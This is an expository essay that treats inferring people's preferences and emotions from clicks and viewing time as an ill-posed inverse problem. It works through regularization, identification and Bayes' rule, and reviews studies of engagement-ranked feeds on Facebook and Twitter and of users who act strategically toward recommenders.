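# Inferring Mental States from Behavior as an Ill-Posed Inverse Problem

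## What makes reading minds from behavior an ill-posed inverse problem?

An inverse problem is the task of working back from observed effects to their hidden causes. Examples include reconstructing the inside of a body from X-rays measured outside it and mapping rock layers from earthquake waves. Inferring what people want, believe or feel from what they do is also an inverse problem, because behavior is the effect and the unrecorded mental state is one of its causes. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it may have no solution, if several solutions may fit, or if a slight change in the data or the model may change the solution greatly. Inference from behavior to mental states can go wrong in all three ways. Recommender systems, which choose and order films, posts or products for each user, depend on that inference.

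### From clicks to a ranking

A recommender works mostly from behavioral traces, which are recorded actions or their by-products, such as a click, a skip, a purchase, or the number of seconds a video played. Researchers call these traces implicit feedback when a recommender treats them as evidence of liking. Explicit feedback consists of the ratings and answers that users give on purpose. *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* (Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, 2018) sorts the traces into five families: examining an item (viewing time, repeat plays, purchases), keeping it for later, referring others to it, annotating it, and writing or editing something oneself. The paper treats the difference between implicit and explicit feedback as a matter of degree. For example, a user who gives a song five stars rates the song on purpose but also gives an unintended hint about their opinion of the artist.

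Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a television recommender on viewing records alone, and their paper shows how a ranking comes out of them. For each viewer $u$ and show $i$ they record a number $r_{ui}$, the number of times the viewer watched the show in full, so that 0.7 means 70% of one viewing and 2 means two complete viewings. From this they derive an assumed preference $p_{ui}$, which is 1 if the viewer watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. They also derive a confidence, $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$, and found that $\alpha = 40$ worked well. One complete viewing therefore carries a confidence of 41, and a show never watched a confidence of 1. The program then gives every viewer and every show a list of numbers, $x_u$ and $y_i$, and adjusts the lists to minimize

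$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\Big).$$

The first term pulls the product of a viewer's list and a show's list toward the assumed preference, and gives more weight to errors on high-confidence pairs. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the numbers in the lists small. The program then recommends the available shows with the largest products.

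The procedure's only psychological assumption is in the line that converts watching into $p_{ui} = 1$. Hu and colleagues write of users that "we can only guess their preferences and true motives," since a purchase may be a gift and a television may be playing to someone asleep. They use the confidence weight to address this, reasoning that a single event can have many causes, while a recurring one is more likely to reflect taste. The weight helps with accidents but does little about causes that recur as reliably as taste does, such as falling asleep in front of the same channel every night.

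### Sonar and the forward model

Inferring what people like from what they watch requires a model of how liking affects watching. The need for a model is more obvious in the case of sonar. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a submarine commander who has no windows or lights, only a record of how long each pulse of sound took to return. To convert those times into distances, the commander needs physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity, among other things.

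In the simplest case, an object at distance $d$, in water where sound travels at speed $v$, returns an echo after time $t = 2d/v$. This equation is a forward model, which describes how the hidden cause produces the observation. Solving for distance gives $d = vt/2$. If sound travels at about 1,500 meters per second, an echo after two seconds puts the object 1,500 meters away. This inverse problem is easy because each echo time corresponds to exactly one distance, and a 1% error in the speed of sound produces a 1% error in the distance.

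For behavior, the corresponding forward model would be a function $b = f(m, s)$, in which a mental state $m$ and a situation $s$ together produce behavior $b$. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people overlook the need for such a model because behavioral data, unlike sonar data, look as if anybody could read them directly, which they say is an illusion in many applications. A system that treats a click as a preference still assumes an $f$, the simplest one available, in which people click on what they like. A forward model of behavior is also harder to test than one for sonar. Engineers can measure the speed of sound separately and test their equation against objects at known distances, but no psychologist can place a known preference in a person's head and observe the resulting behavior.

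### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in 1902, in a paper on partial differential equations. According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), he later insisted that a solution that varies considerably with a small change in the data is not really a solution in the physical sense, but another mathematician first stated all three conditions for a well-posed problem. The conditions are that a solution exists, that it is unique, and that it depends continuously on the data, so small changes in the data make only small changes in the solution. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, note that forward problems generally meet these conditions and that inverse problems typically break at least one.

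Existence fails when no hidden cause could have produced exactly the observed data. In physical measurement, the usual reason is noise, which pushes a reading outside the range of anything the forward model can generate. Choices that form a cycle are a clearer example. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. If the forward model assumes that choices follow a fixed ranking, no ranking fits, because tea would have to rank above itself. An analyst can account for the choices by allowing for slips, or by letting tastes vary with the time of day, but either change replaces the forward model with a different one, and the analyst cannot tell from these choices alone which replacement is right.

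Uniqueness fails when several causes fit equally well. In linear problems the typical reason is a shortage of equations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the minutes a person spends on a certain kind of video equal a contribution $L$ from liking plus a contribution $H$ from habit, and that the person watches for ten minutes:

$$L + H = 10.$$

Liking may account for all ten minutes, for three of them, or for none. If habit can contribute more than ten, the person may even dislike the videos. Every combination of liking and habit that adds up to ten minutes fits the data perfectly, so goodness of fit can't help us choose between them. Signal processing has the same problem. *Bayesian inference for inverse problems* gives a deblurring example in which three different input signals produce practically indistinguishable outputs.

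Stability fails when a unique answer exists but small errors in the data can change it greatly. The textbook case is differentiation, which recovers a rate of change from a measured curve. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) considers a measurement error of the form $\delta \sin(2\pi k x)$, a ripple of height $\delta$ and frequency $k$. Taking the derivative multiplies the ripple's height by $2\pi k$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, an error of at most 0.01 in the measured curve becomes an error of up to about 6.3 in the derivative.

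Psychological inference can be just as sensitive to small errors, which may lie in the model as well as in the data. Suppose the example includes another trace, such as a score for how soon the person comes back, and habit affects it slightly more strongly than it affects viewing time, so that $L + 1.1H = 10.5$. Subtracting the viewing-time equation gives $0.1H = 0.5$, so habit and liking each contribute five minutes. But if the psychologist who supplied the figure of 1.1 was slightly off and the true figure is 1.05, then $0.05H = 0.5$, and habit contributes all ten minutes and liking none. An error of less than 5% in one coefficient has changed the estimate of liking from five minutes to zero. Schönlieb and Shumaylov call systems of this kind ill-conditioned. The estimate is this sensitive because the two traces respond to liking and habit in nearly the same way, as one would expect of many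 pairs of signals collected on the same screen.

### Picking one answer among many

Engineers do not give up on ill-posed problems. They replace the problem with a nearby one that is well-posed, a step known as regularization. In the form that Schönlieb and Shumaylov present, one looks for the $u$ that minimizes

$$\|Au - y\|^2 + \alpha R(u),$$

where $y$ is the data, $A$ the forward model, $R$ a penalty on solutions that seem unrealistic, and $\alpha$ the weight of that penalty. Take $R = L^2 + H^2$ in the one-equation example, a penalty that favors small contributions. The minimum lies at $L = H = 10/(2+\alpha)$, which approaches five and five as the weight shrinks to zero. There is now one stable answer. But an analyst who thinks habit is rarer than liking might prefer the penalty $L^2 + 4H^2$, and that yields eight minutes of liking and two of habit. Both answers fit the observed ten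 minutes. The penalty made the choice.

Schönlieb and Shumaylov state a theorem that, for a suitably curved penalty, this method always has a minimizer, which is unique and varies continuously with the data. As the noise vanishes, and the weight $\alpha$ with it at a suitable rate, the minimizer converges to the solution with the lowest penalty among all those that fit the data. The theorem does not guarantee that this solution is the true one, which depends on whether reality has the property that the penalty favors. In medical imaging there is often good reason to think it does, since anatomists know roughly what bodies look like. Even there the method can mislead. Schönlieb and Shumaylov show a scan reconstructed from a limited range of angles in which a neural network invented structures that were not in the body, even though it scored better on the standard measures of image quality.

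The same method has a probabilistic interpretation, in which the penalty represents a prior, or how plausible each solution was before the data came in. This interpretation shows more clearly where the answer comes from, because it returns a whole distribution of solutions. However, it does not supply the missing information. Once the data have fixed the sum at ten, the prior alone determines the relative plausibility of the points along the line $L + H = 10$.

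The econometrician Manski (2026) reports that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* reviews the tradition of defending the simplest solution as more than a convenience, from Occam's razor to current machine learning. He grants that simplicity may have a clear meaning and a real use where algorithms differ in how much computation they need. In recommenders, too, a preference for simplicity can be useful without being evidence of what people like. Hu and colleagues include the $\lambda$ term in their formula as a regularizer, to stop the model from fitting quirks of its training data. It helps select among lists of numbers that reproduce the assumed preferences. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't test the earlier assumption, made by setting $p_{ui}$ to 1, that watching meant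 liking.

### Noise and identification

Billions of records let a platform overcome only some of these difficulties. Viewing times vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the person's stable tendencies, and averaging reduces this variation. If single viewings vary with a standard deviation of four minutes, the standard error of the average is 0.4 minutes for 100 independent viewings and 0.04 minutes for 10,000. With enough viewings, the platform can estimate the sum $L + H$ as precisely as it likes, but it still can't tell how much of that sum is $L$.

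Manski separates the two limits by distinguishing statistical theory, which deals with what a sample reveals about a population, from the study of identification, which deals with the difficulties that remain when the sample grows without bound. He says identification is often the dominant difficulty. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) quotes a formal definition from the literature on causal inference. A quantity is identified, given certain assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of data also give that quantity the same value. Liking is not identified in the example, since a model with ten minutes of liking and a model with three imply the same viewing times. Economists call such models observationally equivalent.

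Maclaren and Nicholson point out that identification, defined this way, is only the uniqueness condition on Hadamard's list. An identified quantity can still be impossible to estimate, because an unstable solution requires perfect knowledge of the data distribution, which no finite sample provides. They call a quantity "estimable" only if it meets all three conditions. In the pair of equations with the coefficient 1.1, liking is identified, but an error of 0.1 in the return score shifts the estimate of habit by a minute, so the platform needs far more data than it would to estimate the sum. No amount of such data would correct the coefficient if the psychologist got it wrong.

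Even when a quantity is not identified, we may still know something about it. If neither contribution can be negative, liking accounts for between zero and ten minutes. If we also have good reason to think that habit never contributes more than three, liking accounts for at least seven. Econometricians then call liking partially identified, because the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Manski argues for reporting such ranges because they show that stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions. He complains that researchers commonly make assumptions they cannot defend in order to report a single number.

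### The inversion problem

People who build recommender systems had raised the problem of hidden states before anyone framed it as inversion. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) criticized their own field for behaviorism, by which they meant relying on implicit feedback over ratings, judging systems by experiments on user activity, and setting aside what users say when it conflicts with what they do. One of their examples came from a 2014 conference talk by Neil Hunt about Netflix. The company's key metric was whether people watched, which could not distinguish a subscriber who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

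Ekstrand and Willemsen saw two ways to interpret a user who says one thing and does another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case a recommender should follow the behavior. Or the user may be unhappy with the behavior and want to change it, in which case following it makes matters worse. They acknowledged that implicit feedback is far more plentiful than ratings and gives better results in many applications. Xavier Amatriain, drawing on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, had judged it better "almost always." Ekstrand and Willemsen were interested in the remaining cases, such as users who want to eat more healthily or escape a feed full of posts they read only to be annoyed.

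Kleinberg and colleagues define an inversion problem as a task whose goal involves a mental state that the behavioral data do not directly measure. Their leading example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders food accordingly. It keeps milk in stock and finds new foods that the owner enjoys. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to limit how many they ate by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the owner eats Doritos, so it orders large bags, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

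Eating depends on what the owner wants and on what is within reach, but the pantry's forward model leaves out reach. This omission never shows up as a prediction error, because the pantry predicts that the owner will finish the Doritos, and the owner does. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argue that the failures of machine learning on behavior tend to stay hidden, since the usual test compares predictions with further behavior, and the pantry passes. More data would improve the predictions without correcting the omission. They argue that the pantry lacks an account of how mental states produce behavior, one precise enough to be inverted.

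The argument applies beyond snacks and self-control, for example to algorithms that read X-rays. Such an algorithm usually learns from what radiologists said about earlier X-rays, while its makers want the radiologists' considered expert judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A program trained to match their statements learns the errors caused by fatigue along with the expertise. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, typically nobody records how long the radiologist had been working.

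The pantry is fictional, and the evidence about real feeds is mixed in strength. Kleinberg and colleagues point to randomized experiments in which people who left social media became happier. Those experiments compare having a platform with not having it, so they cannot show that the ranking caused the harm. An audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan comes closer. The News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, although users said they valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own group. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people act on more deliberately, did not show the pattern. The two products differ in other ways too, but time pressure appeared to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment, which supports the idea that the feed had learned the bias from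 hasty clicks.

What counts as a failure depends on what the system is for. By "preferences" Kleinberg and colleagues mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. They also state that if a ranking algorithm's deeper goal is simply to maximize engagement, there is no inversion problem, since engagement is in the data. This explains why they stipulate in the pantry story that the manufacturer profits only if the owner enjoys the pantry in the long run. Maker and owner then want the same thing, and faulty inference alone fills the cupboard with Doritos. A platform that earns money from attention may not share its users' interests in this way. Its feed could be full of temptations because the company predicted behavior correctly and wanted that behavior, and a better theory of the user's mind would not by itself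 change what the company chose to maximize.

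## What different states of mind can lie behind the same click or long view?

In 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, published much the same objection to behaviorism. The behaviorism they attacked is a doctrine about what minds are, which is stronger than the research habit that Ekstrand and Willemsen criticized under the same name. According to this doctrine, wanting or believing something is simply having a tendency to behave in certain ways. Believing that it will rain, for instance, would be a tendency to carry an umbrella and take in the washing.

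Chisholm and Geach replied that no such tendency goes with the belief alone. People who expect rain carry umbrellas only if they want to stay dry. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in the market-place at Uttoxeter as a penance. If Johnson stood there waiting for a shower, he was acting on an expectation of rain, but no onlooker could have recognized this without knowing that he wanted to get wet. What a desire leads someone to do depends on beliefs in the same way, since somebody who wants to stay dry but expects sunshine leaves the umbrella at home. A behaviorist therefore can't define a belief by the behavior it causes without mentioning desires, or define a desire that way without mentioning beliefs. Anyone who tries to infer a mental state from an action has to choose among the many combinations of desire and belief that could have produced it.

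### Clicking on a false belief

Suppose a headline reads "Mill Street bridge to close for six months," and a woman who drives over a Mill Street bridge every morning clicks on it. The article turns out to be about a bridge in another country. She clicked because she wanted to know about her route to work and believed the article would tell her. The platform records only that she opened the article. A recommender that treats the click as implicit feedback will wrongly infer that she is interested in foreign roadworks.

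A simple forward model shows how belief and desire trade off. Let $p$ be the chance, in the user's own estimate, that the page contains what she is looking for, $v$ the value to her of finding it, and $c$ the effort of opening the page. She clicks if

$$p\,v > c.$$

Suppose $c = 1$. A mildly curious user who feels sure of the headline might have $p = 0.9$ and $v = 2$, so $pv = 1.8$. A desperate user who doubts the headline might have $p = 0.2$ and $v = 9$, so $pv$ is again $1.8$. Both click. From the click, the analyst learns only that $v > 1/p$ and, since $p$ is at most 1, that $v > 1$. So $v$ is only partially identified, with a lower limit but no upper one. Even the lower limit applies to what the user hoped to find, which may not be on the page.

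The 1957 objection entered the debate about recommenders through economics, where "revealed preference" means the preference inferred from a person's choices. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that revealed preferences are open to the same objections as behaviorism, citing a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block. Their example is someone who reads about sport and celebrities and skips the news about the economy and the climate. The reader may prefer sport, but may also value the serious news and be too tired for it after work, want something to talk about with friends who like sport, or feel unsure of understanding economics. Each explanation suggests a different recommendation. A tired reader might want the skipped news on Saturday morning, and an unsure one might welcome a clearer article about the economy.

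### Other causes of the same trace

People whose beliefs are accurate can still have different goals. One viewer may watch a 20-minute video about knee surgery to the end because she is a physiotherapist, another because his own operation is next week, and a third out of fascination. A man who buys a baby monitor for his sister leaves the same purchase record as a new father. If the store then shows him advertisements for diapers, it has drawn the wrong conclusion about his needs from an accurate record of his purchase.

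Strong feelings of opposite kinds can keep people watching. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that clicks and viewing times disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions such as anger, fear and envy, because these reactions are frequent and similar across people, and therefore easy to predict. In one of her examples, a teenager lingers over pictures of idealized bodies. The teenager may feel admiration, or envy that leaves them feeling worse, and a ranking algorithm that has only the viewing time will supply more such pictures in either case. The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute how far social media causes poor mental health.

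Habit and weak self-control produce behavior that people may not endorse on reflection. Morewedge and colleagues point out that most smokers want to quit, so a system that learned from purchases would wrongly infer that smokers prefer to keep smoking. They also describe Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow shows. In one experiment they cite, Facebook users who were paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks used Facebook 22% less afterwards. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the earlier use was habitual. They may be right, but the drop is also behavior, and it has more than one possible cause. Some users may have discovered during the four weeks that they liked something else better, which would mean that their beliefs about the alternatives had changed.

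Inattention can also produce long views and clicks. A video may keep playing while its viewer cooks in the next room. People click on the first search result partly because it is first. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss this "position bias," which researchers measured by tracking people's eye movements as they read search results. Many readers stop at a result that seems good enough and never look at a better one further down. Search engine designers could correct for this bias once they knew about it, although they were still far from knowing everything in a searcher's mind.

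The user may also have had nothing better to choose from. Someone who watches one of ten films on a long flight may have preferred it to the other nine and still not have liked it. The way a choice is presented can matter as much as the list of options. Morewedge and colleagues note that employees save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it comes out of their present pay. An algorithm trained on the first group would infer that people want to save a lot, and one trained on the second would infer that they want to save little. On platforms, the options also depend on what earlier users did. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated and downloaded songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, many downloads resulted from a song's place on the page. The early leaders pulled further ahead, and a song's quality,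 measured in a separate control group, predicted its popularity poorly.

Finally, people sometimes act with the algorithm in mind, for example by skipping a song they enjoy because they worry the app will then play little else. These causes can also combine. A person may open an app out of habit, stop at a post because it is at the top, and keep looking at it out of anger.

### Why emotions are a step further away

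Emotions are harder to infer than goals or beliefs if they influence behavior only through goals and beliefs. Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, build this assumption into a model intended for robots that assist people. In the model, people act on their current beliefs and goals, and emotions can change a goal or bias what a person believes. Anxiety can make someone want to avoid a stressful situation, for instance, and a cheerful person expects good weather while a gloomy one expects rain. Emotions in turn come from beliefs, alone or together with goals and long-standing preferences. For example, a person who wanted to go out becomes sad when they believe bad weather is coming.

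Working back from an action to an emotion therefore takes two steps, from the action to a goal and a belief, and from these to the emotion that shaped them. Each step has several possible answers. Suppose two employees spend the same amount of time reading an article about layoffs at their company to the end. One is afraid and wants to find out whether her department is on the list. The other is angry and wants material for a reply to management. A third employee is as afraid as the first, but her fear makes her avoid the subject, so she closes the page after the headline. The first step alone would not distinguish the first employee's fear from the second's anger, and a rule that linked long reading to fear would miss the third employee's fear.

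Patrício and Jamshidnejad propose inferring emotions by comparing what a person does with what the observer would predict from the person's beliefs and goals alone. The observer attributes any difference to an emotion that arose earlier. This requires knowing or inferring the person's beliefs and goals at two or more successive moments. If the observer is wrong about what the employee believed before she opened the article, the prediction will also be wrong, and the observer will mistake that error for an emotion.

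The evidence for the model is thin. Patrício and Jamshidnejad compared its estimates with the survey answers of 15 people about situations such as planning an outdoor activity after checking the weather forecast. This tested the links among beliefs, goals and emotions, but not the inference from actions. Some emotional reactions also may not pass through a goal. People flinch at a frightening picture before they decide anything, and pausing over a photograph of a car crash may be more like a flinch than a choice. When an emotion does act directly, one of the two steps disappears, but the observer still has to tell a pause caused by horror from one caused by interest.

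### What one finished video can tell us

Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, makes it possible to calculate how much a long view contributes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who starts a certain video is in exactly one of three states. From past experience the platform thinks that 50% of them enjoy it, 30% are angry at it, and 20% are not paying attention. Viewers who enjoy the video watch it to the end 80% of the time. So do the angry ones, who want to hear the worst of it. Inattentive viewers let it run to the end 40% of the time. For each mental state $m$, the probability after a finished view is

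$$P(m \mid \text{finished}) = \frac{P(\text{finished} \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(\text{finished} \mid m')\,P(m')}.$$

| State | Probability before | Chance of finishing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Angered | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Inattentive | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The finished view is real evidence. It cuts the probability that the viewer was inattentive from 20% to 11%, and it raises the probability of enjoyment from 50% to 56%. A platform could truthfully report that people who finish the video are more likely to have enjoyed it than people who merely start it. But they are also more likely to have been angry, and by the same factor of about 1.11. The ratio of enjoyment to anger was 5 to 3 before the view and remains 5 to 3 after it, because

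$$\frac{P(\text{enjoyed} \mid \text{finished})}{P(\text{angered} \mid \text{finished})} = \frac{0.8}{0.8} \times \frac{0.5}{0.3} = \frac{5}{3}.$$

If the viewer gives up halfway, the probabilities become about 0.36 for enjoyment, 0.21 for anger and 0.43 for inattention. The ratio of enjoyment to anger is still 5 to 3. Nothing the viewer does with this video changes that ratio from the one the platform started with. An analyst who started by assuming that 30% of viewers enjoy the video and 50% are angry would put anger at 56% and enjoyment at 33% after the same finished view.

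The result depends on the two chances of finishing being exactly equal, which is unlikely in practice. If angry viewers finished 90% of the time instead of 80%, a finished view would lower the ratio from about 1.67 (5 to 3) to about 1.48. This gives the platform a little information, but to use it the platform would need to know the 90% figure, which it can't learn from viewing records that don't show who was angry.

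### Hasty choices on Facebook

How far do the invented numbers resemble real platforms? Three studies each look for one kind of cause, and none of them relies on engagement records alone. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied haste. They start from a forward model in which a user clicks on a post with probability

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u(1 - b g)}}.$$

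Here $u$ is the value of the post to the user, $g$ is 1 if the author belongs to a different group from the user (the "out-group") and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the strength of the user's bias, which the model assumes to be greater when people choose quickly. Suppose a post has $u = 2$ and a hurried user has $b = 0.5$. The chance of a click is 88% if the author belongs to the user's own group and 73% if the author belongs to the out-group. A post from the user's own group with $u = 1$ also has a 73% chance of a click, so an algorithm that leaves out $b$ will estimate the out-group post's value to the user at half its true value.

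To see whether haste increases bias, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation under an invented name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The names were assigned at random, so differences in film quality could not explain any effect of a name. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes, a warning that this was not much, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. Unhurried participants chose films recommended by members of their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than the other films, which they chose about 18% of the time. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points.

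In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the preference for the participants' own group was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 with it, and neither figure was statistically significant. The direct evidence that haste changed what people chose therefore comes only from the first experiment. Agan and colleagues then trained recommenders on the choices from both experiments. Recommenders trained on hurried choices raised own-group films more than those trained on unhurried choices, by 2.7 places compared with about one in the first experiment, and by 3.3 compared with 1.9 in the second. Their explanation is that an algorithm averages over many choices, which can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. This is plausible, but it does not explain why hurried choices produced the more biased ranking in the second experiment, where participants showed slightly less bias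 when hurried. With estimates this uncertain, the reversal may be chance.

The larger part of the study is the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. It compared News Feed with Facebook's friend suggestions, People You May Know. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens over Zoom while research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each News Feed. The users rated their friends' posts from 1 (could skip) to 7 (definitely wanted to see). Among posts with the same rating, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. For friend suggestions, which the team recorded for 436 of the users, the data ruled out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places. In India, the team compared Hindus with Muslims among 200 users and found a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed. The estimate for friend suggestions there was small but too uncertain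 to exclude a gap of 0.84 places, so the evidence for a difference between the two products is much weaker than in the American data.

Agan and colleagues also asked 104 of the American users about the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Posts from users' own group made up 45% of the ten posts they said they most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 60% of the ten posts they had last interacted with. Users favored their own group more in their behavior than in their stated preferences, and the feed's ranking fell in between. One would expect this pattern if the feed had learned from behavior that users do not fully endorse.

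This finding does not prove that haste caused the gap. In a separate survey of 300 people, users described their choice of friends as more deliberate than their scrolling through posts. But a reaction or comment is also a message to the friend who wrote the post, and people may send more of them to close friends, out of affection or politeness. Agan and colleagues checked that the News Feed result was not due to relatives alone, but that check does not cover close friends who are not relatives. The comparison between the two products is also weaker because users rated how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was, and familiarity is not a preference. Nobody outside Facebook could inspect how the rankings were produced, so the study can't show which traces the feed used or how much weight it gave them.

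### Anger on Twitter

A study of Twitter (now X) covers both enjoyment and anger, which the worked example could not separate. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users between February 11 and 27, 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement. In April of that year, it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each participant. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed, which gave them a feed without the algorithm's ranking. The participants then went through all of these tweets in a random order and said which emotions each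 tweet's author had expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The engagement ranking contained more tweets that expressed anger than the chronological feed did, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including anger, which rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and happiness, which rose by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. An algorithm that ranks by predicted reactions could produce this result even if it cannot distinguish pleasant reactions from unpleasant ones.

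People rated the tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it selected lower, by 0.18, and among those tweets anger was by far the emotion that the algorithm increased most. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement and stated preference therefore roughly agreed for tweets as a whole but disagreed for political tweets, so a platform would be wrong to treat all engagement as a sign of preference or all of it as a sign of anger.

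Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the same pool of about twenty tweets, using the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and partisanship, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the participant's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. In the Facebook audit, by contrast, users said that they valued posts from both groups about equally. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their political side on purpose, whereas favoring their own race or religion is more often automatic. If so, an analyst who removed every bias from click data would sometimes remove a preference that the user would keep after thinking it over.

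The audit compared feeds and did not observe why a participant lingered on a particular tweet. It therefore can't supply the probability that an angry reader finishes a video or replies to a post, which the calculation with Bayes' rule requires. Participants also read the tweets one after another in a survey, not during ordinary scrolling. They were younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The survey recorded their reactions right after each tweet, so the study can't show whether the effects last. The ranking may also influence which accounts people follow, in which case the chronological feed was not a pure record of their choices.

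### Acting to train the algorithm

All the causes so far operate at the moment of the click. A user who thinks ahead has another reason to act, which is to influence what the platform shows next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe two kinds of users. Faced with an item $Z$, a naive user chooses the behavior $B$ that gives the greatest immediate benefit $U(Z, B)$. A strategic user has a belief about how the algorithm works and chooses a way of behaving that maximizes the expected total over $T$ steps,

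$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right],$$

where each later item depends on how the user behaved toward the earlier ones.

One of their examples is a cat video. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching it is worth 3 to a user who believes the algorithm will respond with ten more cat videos, worth only 1 each because the user will tire of cats. Watching is then worth 13 in total. If the user skips the video, the next ten will be a mixture worth 2 each, or 20 in total. The strategic user therefore skips a video they would have enjoyed, and the platform records a lack of interest. The choice also depends on which traces the user thinks the algorithm uses. Someone who believes it counts only "likes" can watch the whole video and not press the button. Two people who enjoy the video equally may therefore leave different traces because they have different beliefs about the algorithm.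 Chisholm and Geach's point applies here too, with a belief about the algorithm in place of a belief about the weather.

To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom 657 remained after exclusions for technical faults, inattention and extreme values. Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest read that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and some read neither. The player in fact chose all the songs at random, so differences between the groups could not come from the music.

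People's beliefs about the algorithm made a large difference to their behavior. Those who had read about likes and dislikes used them for an average of 11.7 songs, against 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time on average, as if they were sorting the songs rather than enjoying them. The effect was larger among people who often used Spotify or similar services, who presumably cared more about good recommendations. Participants over 35 also gave more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations.

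Participants who read that likes matter may have pressed the button to please the experimenter. Cen and colleagues reply that participants who read the message about listening time, which did not mention likes, gave three fewer likes and dislikes than those who read neither message. Those who expected recommendations also used the pause, back and scroll controls more, although no instruction had mentioned these. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but the theory faces a harder problem. If people adapt to the algorithm to get better recommendations, the message about likes should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations than on those who did not, and the data showed no clear sign of this. Cen and colleagues suggest that people may bring a general belief in the power of likes from other platforms. They also note that some participants may have planned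 ahead out of habit, even when they expected no recommendations. In that case, some behavior that looks strategic is itself a habit, which makes the different causes of behavior harder to separate.

The experiment also can't show how common such behavior is on real platforms. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described doing something similar, such as browsing in "incognito" mode, keeping separate accounts for different moods, or ignoring things they liked to avoid getting too much of them. But the question gave examples of such behavior to people who had spent ten minutes with an algorithm that was supposedly learning from them, which may have raised the number. Some users also try to influence what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports that 32 of 100 surveyed users of recommendation platforms had at some point interacted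 with content, or avoided it, for this reason. The paper also describes campaigns in which users deliberately engage with posts that they think the algorithm is suppressing. Someone who joins such a campaign may like a post without having much interest in it.

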